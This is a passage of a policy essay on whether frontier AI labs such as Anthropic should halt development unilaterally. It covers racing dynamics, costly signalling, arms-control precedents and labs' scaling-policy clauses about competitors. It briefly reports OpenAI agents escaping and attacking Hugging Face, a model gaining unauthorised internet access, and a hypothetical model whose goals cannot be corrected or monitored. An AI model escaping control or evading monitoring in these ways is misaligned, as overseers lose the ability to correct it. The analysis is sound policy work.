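Even if a leading lab does all this good, it may do more harm by making everyone else hurry. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, left in the summer of 2026, partly out of doubt that the company's existence was making the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with important precedents in safety and transparency, valuable alignment research and real sacrifices, including delaying its next pretraining run. But Zarkesh believes Anthropic has significantly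 accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers who trained their models on the outputs of its own (a technique called distillation), and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Calvin's list supports the same conclusion. Besides the computing deals, it includes an in-house chip design team, heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. That may answer a charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business at a frontier lab still speeds up the field.

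Nobody can measure how much of the acceleration Anthropic caused. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic had Claude on general sale, so Anthropic did not start the commercial race, and Google would have had to respond to OpenAI anyway. But a third strong competitor probably had some effect on the other two.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and a "race to the top" on safety practices, and drawing its rivals into both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful engineering and moderate caution are enough, spreading those habits could justify some extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks they aren't enough, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals who fully met that standard would still be unsafe, and would reach superintelligence sooner. He adds that Amodei's footnote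 removes much of the excuse for racing to superintelligence, since a company can race to the top from second place.

### What Anthropic said about advancing the frontier

Some of the anger at Anthropic comes from people who believed it had promised not to add to the race. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter reported that an employee had recently said the company wanted to stay near the front so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would accelerate the race. The commenter found this reasonable but worried that Claude had been ahead of every other publicly available model when it came out.

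The dispute grew after Anthropic released Claude 3, a strong competitor to OpenAI's best model, in March 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier. Another person, who had discussed this with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more specific policy. Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best ones until someone else raised the public standard. Its early releases were consistent with that account, since Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

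Others remembered a looser commitment. One researcher who later joined the company had expected it to consider each release carefully, but not to refuse to advance the state of the art. Critics also pointed to reports that Amodei had told investors he hoped for a lead that nobody could close. A defender replied that this needn't contradict the stricter policy some people remembered, because a lab can be far ahead in private without releasing its best model.

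None of the people in the dispute produced a written promise. There is good evidence that several of them, including an investor, came away believing there was some limit, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic ever committed to one. The change of policy matters more to the case for a careful lab than the question of blame, because an argument that justified the earlier policy does not necessarily justify the later one. A lab that studies frontier models but never sets the public pace gives its rivals much less reason to hurry. Zarkesh describes how Anthropic moved away from that position. It was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to regard pushing progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

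### Founding a lab, leading the race and halting now

Whether Anthropic is good for the world doesn't settle whether it should halt, because founding a lab, staying at the frontier and halting now are different decisions with different alternatives.

Anthropic's founders could have stayed at OpenAI and argued for caution, or done safety research at an organisation that trained no frontier models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually gives every team more reason to take risks, which counts against founding a lab in most conditions. But stopping would not undo the effects of Anthropic's founding, because its rivals would keep the techniques, customers and investors they have already gained from the race.

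Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent if Anthropic had never existed and is 24 per cent with Anthropic in the race. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the chance might rise to 25 per cent, because its rivals would continue at the same speed without its safety research. In that case, founding Anthropic would have been a mistake, but closing it now would be one too. A two-month halt could still be right if it lowered the chance to 23 per cent.

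A lab can stay close enough to the front to hire well, study strong models and be heard in Washington without always trying to be first. Amodei's footnote implies that a lab that did this would lose some of its influence, but not most of it. The lab would have to weigh that loss against however much it reduced the pressure on other labs.

Whether a lab should halt now depends on what it would lose during the halt and afterwards. A company with Anthropic's money would lose little of its ability to do safety research or influence governments in six weeks. Over several years it could lose most of both, as its models aged and officials turned to labs with newer ones. The five reasons for staying at the front are therefore much better arguments against leaving the race than against pausing briefly.

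Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic has done more good than harm, but does not conclude that it should close. Zarkesh thinks it is now in an "extraordinary position" to improve the course of AI, and asks it in the letter to trust its competitors more and accept a shared way of pacing frontier development, even if that somewhat weakens its competitive position. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find this hard, because its case for racing rests on distrust of the other labs and would weaken if it trusted them more.

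In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a long-standing critic of the race to superintelligence, is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, a lab's influence can justify staying at the front only if the lab uses it to make the race less necessary, even when that means losing some of its lead.

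## Whether rivals follow an example

A lab that wants to reduce the need to race can lobby for rules, or it can stop some of its own work and hope that others do the same. If the leading lab stops and the runner-up follows, they can delay frontier progress for longer than either could alone.

A halt could spread in several ways. It could convince rivals that the lab believes its own warnings. It could alarm voters and officials, who can bind every lab. It also means other companies can no longer tell worried employees that nobody else is stopping. All of this depends on whether people believe the lab halted for the reason it gives.

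### Why people believe a costly act

Anyone can write an essay about danger, whether or not they are afraid. Game theorists therefore give more weight to costly signals, which are acts that people believe because they require a sacrifice. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that only someone who cares enough about an issue will make the sacrifice, so the act reveals how much they care.

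A halt shows that a lab fears a catastrophe only if a lab without that fear would lose more by halting than it would gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any lab loses 10 points by halting. A lab that fears a catastrophe expects to gain 15 points if its halt makes rivals more careful, so it halts. A lab that isn't afraid would gain only 4 points of good publicity, so it carries on. An observer who sees a halt can then conclude that the lab is afraid. But if the publicity were worth 12 points, both labs would halt, and the observer couldn't tell which one was afraid.

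CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** come at the start, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** continue into the future, as with regular checks on how data centres use their chips.
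- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Work on models that people can interpret more easily is one example.

A delayed training run is mainly a sunk cost, since the lab can't get the lost weeks back. A waiting period after every new model is an instalment cost, since the lab gives up more time with each one.

Even a very expensive halt shows rivals only what the lab believes. They may accept that the lab is frightened and still think it is wrong, so a lab that wants to change their minds about the danger also has to show them evidence.

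### Osgood's small steps

The best-known plan for using one-sided restraint to start a mutual retreat comes from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. He saw some hope in the arms race itself, because each superpower was already in the habit of answering the other's moves, as The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported. If threats drew threats, concessions might draw concessions. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called the method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American north-west, reproduced his six rules, which amount to this:

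- Start with small risks, and take larger ones only as the opponent responds.
- Vary the steps, using science, trade and law as well as weapons.
- Don't let the opponent predict a step before you announce it.
- Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you aren't.
- Announce each step before you take it, as part of a stated policy, and invite an answer.
- Keep going for a considerable time, even if no answer comes at first.

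President Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the United States would hold no nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two capitals. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that summer, though it still allowed underground tests.

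By autumn the exchange had stalled. According to a study by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and the Soviet Union had begun to make its own offers. The United States then had to match them or damage the goodwill between the two countries. A lab that starts such an exchange could face the same choice if a rival answered a six-week delay with a six-month one.

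It is unclear how much credit Osgood's theory deserves. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* reports that Kennedy knew the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he first heard of GRIT many years later. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, credits Kennedy with using the approach. She also cites another scholar's warning that GRIT does not ensure that a partner who proves trustworthy in small matters will remain so when the stakes are higher. Three other cases, from 1969 to 1991, show that whether a rival follows an example can depend heavily on what each side can see and what it stands to lose.

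### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and said the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. The country had a large nuclear arsenal, so it lost fairly little by giving them up. Biological weapons were also hard to control in battle and could have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States, so the US government had an interest in discouraging everyone from building them.

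The Soviet Union responded publicly by dropping its insistence on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit to the programme until 1992, under President Yeltsin.

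The convention had no system of inspection, so the Soviet Union could get the diplomatic benefit of signing without giving anything up. Nixon was sincere, but that did little to convince the Soviets, who could not look inside American laboratories. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the Americans were merely hiding their work better.

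Similarly, a frontier lab's rivals can't see whether its training run has stopped, and they could announce a matching halt but keep training.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected, but one scientist's pause did not slow the field for long. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to join DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria, using a method simple enough for many laboratories to adopt.

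In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have added DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists around the world complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

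The moratorium had several advantages that an AI lab pausing on its own would lack. The leaders of the field called for it, so the researchers most likely to overtake the others had already agreed to wait. It covered a few named experiments for some months. Researchers also depended on public funders and journal editors, either of whom could punish anyone who ignored it.

There was little money at stake yet, either. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published in The Conversation, cites Asilomar as a success but adds that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Later events in genetics give that view some support. In 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a University of California laboratory used a DNA carrier that the health institutes had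 not yet certified.

### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships, and destroy many of them. He challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with cuts of his own. Bush went further on 28 January 1992, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin responded the next day. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

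Bush didn't wait for Moscow to answer. Koch (2012), in an earlier study of the same initiatives, describes how crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases took their bombers off alert the day after his speech. For the first time in over 30 years, none of the bombers was ready for immediate take-off. Moscow had learned of the plan only hours before the speech. Most of the American steps did not depend on reciprocity. Koch lists two exceptions, a proposed dialogue and a formal agreement that became the START II treaty.

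This is the most encouraging of the three cases, but both sides also had their own reasons to act. American commanders considered nuclear artillery shells troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete, according to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. The failed coup against Gorbachev in August had also made Bush fear instability in the Soviet Union. Sokov and Potter found in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for responding were close to Washington's. Each government already wanted to give up many of the weapons, so Bush's announcement mainly let both do so without years of negotiation.

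Bush therefore gave up little of military value, but his cuts still succeeded as an invitation to the Soviet Union to make its own. AI lab leaders who privately want to slow down might respond to a rival's halt in the same way. But generals could do without the weapons given up in 1991, whereas a lab's future income depends on its next model.

### After Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The model was so good at hacking that the company thought a general release would be irresponsible. Instead, it gave selected technology companies access through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the aim was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible developers had models with the same abilities. Anthropic assumed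 that its rivals would catch up and wanted to use the time before they did, rather than persuade them to stop.

By August, OpenAI was also holding back a model, Astra. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares that month to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the labs had no formal agreement. He traces the change to Mythos but adds that other models then began to hack real organisations. OpenAI restricted Astra four months after Anthropic's announcement, but less than three weeks after it began responding to its own agents' escape. That escape and early evidence that Astra was dangerously good at hacking were sufficient reasons to restrict it, even without Anthropic's example.

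Mythos may still have made OpenAI's decision easier, because Anthropic had already shown that a company could withhold its best model for two months and remain attractive to investors.

Governments responded more visibly than rivals did. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute in response to Mythos. President Trump had issued an executive order on AI by early June, and Amodei wanted it to go further and make testing for the worst risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

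It is hard to know how much of this came from Anthropic's restraint and how much from the model's abilities. Officials would have had at least as much reason to worry if Anthropic had put Mythos on sale. But giving up revenue made the company's warning harder to dismiss as advertising. The White House plan covered releases, the activity Anthropic had halted, but not training. When the labs' leaders asked in September for slower development, Trump refused because he feared losing ground to China.

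### Imitation or the same alarm

Two labs can halt within weeks of each other because one copied the other or because the same events frightened both. Imitation is more likely if the second lab acted after the first lab's announcement, adopted the same specific measure and had suffered no similar incident. Some of the main exchanges between OpenAI and Anthropic after Mythos don't meet all three conditions.

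| One lab's step | The other lab's step | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | Anthropic discloses a partial pause, 31 August | Incidents at both companies |
| Anthropic commits itself to outside evaluators, 12 September | OpenAI agrees to the same step within days | Public alarm over the hacks |
| Anthropic calls for slower development, 12 September | OpenAI stops training its strongest models, 20 September | OpenAI's own model gets unauthorised internet access |
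| Anthropic announces a delay to pretraining, 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence the same day | Months of debate inside both companies |

Anthropic's partial pause had already lasted several weeks when the company disclosed it, so it may well have begun before OpenAI announced anything. The disclosure is more likely than the pause to have followed OpenAI's example, because Anthropic would have found it awkward to stay silent once OpenAI had been open about stopping.

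Amodei's account also suggests a shared cause. In September he attributed his change of mind to the faster pace of AI development since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He did not give OpenAI's pause as a reason. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. But incidents alone don't explain everything, because if they did, one would expect more than two companies to have announced halts in training.

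The promise to admit outside evaluators is the best evidence of imitation. Anthropic made this specific commitment alone, and OpenAI had agreed to it by 15 September, EconoTimes reported. According to the same article, the hacks may have forced both companies to agree. Admitting evaluators doesn't by itself delay any work, so this example supports the view that rivals more readily copy safety practices that don't slow them down than halts.

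By early December, the responses to the November delay were still mostly statements. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but did not match the delay. They probably had most of the essay ready before Amodei's appeared, so it is weak evidence that they were answering him. No other frontier lab had announced a similar delay. Five days is too soon to call the example a failure, since a rival might need weeks to decide whether to postpone a training run.

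The halts also differ in how well they followed Osgood's rules. OpenAI announced its August pause after it had ended and did not ask anyone to join. Anthropic announced its delay while it was going on and presented it as part of a policy. Gangwar reports that Anthropic wanted other labs to do the same. Anthropic also took several different steps at once. But its invitation was general, and it did not say what a particular rival could do that would lead it to wait longer.

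In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude but held it back, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT first. Few people outside Anthropic knew of the decision, so it could hardly have set an example for rivals.

The size of a halt also matters. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that a 14-day waiting period is like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. A rival could instead reason that if the company that warns most loudly thinks two weeks is a reasonable first step, the danger may not be very urgent. Osgood would defend a small beginning, but only as the first of several steps.

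### A three-month halt

Supporters of a lone halt think rivals would respond differently to a much larger step. In one scenario that circulated online after Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement, the company stops all capabilities work for three months and puts its resources into safety. It lets outsiders verify the halt, says publicly that somebody could soon create an uncontrollable AI by accident, and asks the other labs to stop and help.

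The author expects enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to stop too, as their leaders have said they would if others did. Politicians would see that a successful company was frightened enough to risk its position. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might carry on, but the author doubts they could catch up much in three months. Investors might even approve, since Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use seemed to help its reputation more than it hurt its revenue.

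Critics replied that the military dispute is a poor guide, because Anthropic lost a customer then but kept improving its models, and customers might react very differently if it stopped. Another critic said a company can pause alone only once, with a very low chance of starting a worldwide pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since halted work more than once and resumed it, which has weakened the claim that a company can pause only once. The claim about a worldwide pause remains untested, since neither company stopped everything.

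The best reply is that powerful people won't accept an unusual and expensive decision unless they can see what frightened the person who made it. A company that halted without explaining why might look irrational. An earlier piece of fiction imagined Anthropic pausing with little explanation, after which five countries quickly issued a joint statement. Several readers found the world's reaction implausible. One recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid but published no proof, and he was back within five days.

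A more believable version begins with a specific failure. Anthropic's researchers find that their newest model is dangerous because it has goals they can't correct and they can't reliably monitor it. They spend several weeks trying every repair they know. The company then shows its results to METR, to the British government's AI Security Institute and to the other labs, some of which have seen similar problems in their own models. Amodei, with government scientists beside him, asks Congress to make everyone stop. Anthropic's own halt makes the evidence more convincing, and rivals who believe it have a reason to halt for their own safety.

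This version assumes that the danger leaves clear evidence before it is too late, and that Anthropic can publish the evidence without teaching others how to build the same thing. It also needs several lucky events in a row. Even a successful halt would not include everyone. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to obey it, and that some of them don't want to. That is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a three-month halt, because the world would still gain some time if only OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic.

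### A signal to China

The AI Futures Project makes a similar claim about countries. Part of Lifland's case for an early American pause is that it would "signal seriousness to China". The reasoning resembles Osgood's. Beijing has little reason to trust an American warning about AI while American companies develop it as fast as they can, but might take the warning more seriously if those companies stopped and gave up part of their lead.

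A pause by one company would send a much weaker signal. Chinese officials would see that other American labs were still working and that the president had rejected a slowdown. They might also be unsure whether the company was independent of the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's call for a pause partly as long-term positioning and describes how the company built a public story about AI safety from early on. It also notes that the proposed pause would require both the United States and China to take part.

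Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties they describe would also affect a pause. First, power may shift. A government with aggressive aims might make a large sacrifice today if it expected AI to bring it far greater gains later, so other countries couldn't infer much from its restraint. Second, a government's aims can change, through an election or because gaining power gives it new ambitions. China could believe that today's American leaders were sincere and still expect the next ones to race.

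These problems are less severe if China is only uncertain about American intentions, because a modest signal might then be enough to start talks. But if the United States paused early and China did not respond, the United States would have a smaller lead left when its models became more dangerous and a pause might do more good. Lifland accepts that risk because he thinks the present lead is far too short to make superintelligence safe anyway. Someone who expects alignment to take only a year or two has more reason to save the lead for later.

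### Doubts about motive

A costly signal fails if observers think the lab is profiting from it. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. He thinks all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

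The Associated Press reported that the listing went ahead on 19 November and that Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Anthropic therefore can't have announced the delay to raise the price of the new shares. But the company had collected the investors' money before it told the public that its next model would be late.

The EconoTimes article raises the possibility that the September call was a "strategic retreat". A voluntary slowdown might help the leading labs delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The labs could also use the time to earn back what they had spent, and a pause would give them an excuse if their models had stopped improving.

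David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the charge most harshly in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The term means that a company bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by asking for rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't.

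Most of these suspicions concern rules for the whole industry. A law that slowed every lab could preserve Anthropic's lead, and costly standards could keep new competitors out. A lone halt would instead let rivals catch up, which a company trying to preserve the current ranking would not want. Sacks and Karpf could answer that a short halt is a small sacrifice for a favourable law, and Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. The halt is therefore a more convincing signal if the law would also hurt the company asking for it.

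Other suspicions do apply to a lone halt. Siegler mentions cynics who think the labs are short of computing power or want to slow their spending before going public. A company in that position would lose little by pausing and could present a budget decision as a moral one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up is evidence against the idea that progress had stalled, but outsiders would find it much harder to rule out a shortage of chips or money at a particular company in a particular month.

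### What would make a halt believable

A lab could begin by publishing the reason for its halt in enough detail for outside specialists to test it. If publishing some details would help attackers or competitors, the lab could share those details privately with government scientists and its rivals' safety teams. This would help even if people doubted the lab's motives, because others could reproduce the evidence instead of taking the lab's word for it.

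A lab could also halt in a way that an insincere company would be unwilling to copy. Gangwar reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during its delay. That work was useful, but any company with valuable secrets would want it done. A lab would send a clearer signal by making a sacrifice that brought it no private benefit, such as handing its idle chips to outside safety researchers or supporting a rule that would burden it more than its competitors.

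Outsiders would have to confirm that the work had stopped. The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check, and OpenAI's experience in August showed how easily a company can move its chips from one model to another. Evaluators with access to the lab's computing records could tell whether the halt was genuine, provided the lab didn't choose them, pay them and keep the right to dismiss them.

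The lab could commit itself by announcing in advance the conditions for resuming and letting someone else judge whether it had met them. A promise alone would be less credible from a company that has rewritten earlier promises. After Anthropic revised its safety framework in February 2026, the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that the company now offered "no commitments, only statements of intent".

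Finally, the lab would have to repeat the gesture. Osgood wanted the side that began to continue for a considerable time even if the other side did not respond, and Kennedy and Bush led countries strong enough to do so. A lab that is a month or two ahead can take very few such steps. If rivals do not respond to its first halt, it may lose the lead by halting again, and a halt by a lab that has fallen behind is less useful and easier for rivals to explain away.

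## The promises labs made to stop, and their clauses about competitors

A lab that waits until it has a dangerous model to decide whether to stop will decide under pressure. It will already have paid for the training, customers and investors will expect a product, and a rival may be only weeks behind. A promise made years earlier lets the lab decide while it has little to lose. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the AI labs quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that their company's promise bound it to the mast. They were referring to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

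Such promises usually take an if-then form. If a model can do something dangerous, the company must have a particular safeguard or stop. The threat of stopping gives staff a deadline for building the safeguard and outsiders a standard to hold the company to. But the company has to choose the dangers and the safeguards before anyone knows much about either. It also has to decide what it will do if its rivals make no such promise.

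### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 19 September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic wrote that the scheme obliged it to halt training, delay releases or do both if its ability to build new models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

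Anthropic's promise at first depended very little on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that changed. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this exception, which Anthropic put in a footnote, made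 all its commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic made two smaller changes to its policy in 2025. According to the policy's published list of changes, in March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. Evan Hubinger had relied on a similar promise in 2023, when he told a critic that Anthropic would set the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3.

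In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that the risk of people using a model to make weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed its requirements "when inconvenient".

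Anthropic kept its central promise through both changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still, in the company's words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

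On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident about this and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that could automate that work would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case for the model's safety. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have required at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the model. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after this statement.

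### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and, separately, the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful lab halts alone, the least careful labs set the pace.

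Anthropic unilaterally promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It turned security strong enough to resist most government hackers into a recommendation for the industry.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It mainly changed what it would do by default as models became more dangerous. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

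Anthropic can now continue even if it thinks the industry is imposing a high risk on the world, but it has to justify doing so. If it argues that its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's, it must publish a report on what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report.

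### Appendix A

Anthropic put its remaining promises about competitors in Appendix A, which covers three situations.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
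| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

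Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation it fears most, when a careless rival is close behind, because it then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Even if all but one of its competitors had excellent safeguards, the exception would free Anthropic from having to delay until its own were as good.

Anthropic also admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. Labs can't see one another's unreleased models, so clear evidence about all of them will be rare. Appendix A usually leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors, whereas doubt about its own model's abilities led to stricter safeguards under the previous policy.

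Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has changed the definition twice. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, includes any model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and automated research is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

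Anthropic may now be close to that threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which resembles the policy's test, although the policy is about AI abilities as a whole. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the duties to delay may already matter in practice.

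The three situations are the same in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version on 2 December, according to Anthropic. The main addition to the appendix came in April, when Anthropic wrote that it could also pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic called this a clarification. The company was always free to halt alone, and the addition does not require it to.

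### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The term meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

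This promise binds a lab that is behind, whereas Appendix A mostly concerns a lab that is ahead or level. It would also solve the leader's main problem, because a leader can halt for longer if the runner-up has stopped competing. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to success, so it has been able to keep competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without openly renouncing the promise.

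OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more specific rules. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. That last condition is stronger than anything in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not say how far the company could lower its safeguards.

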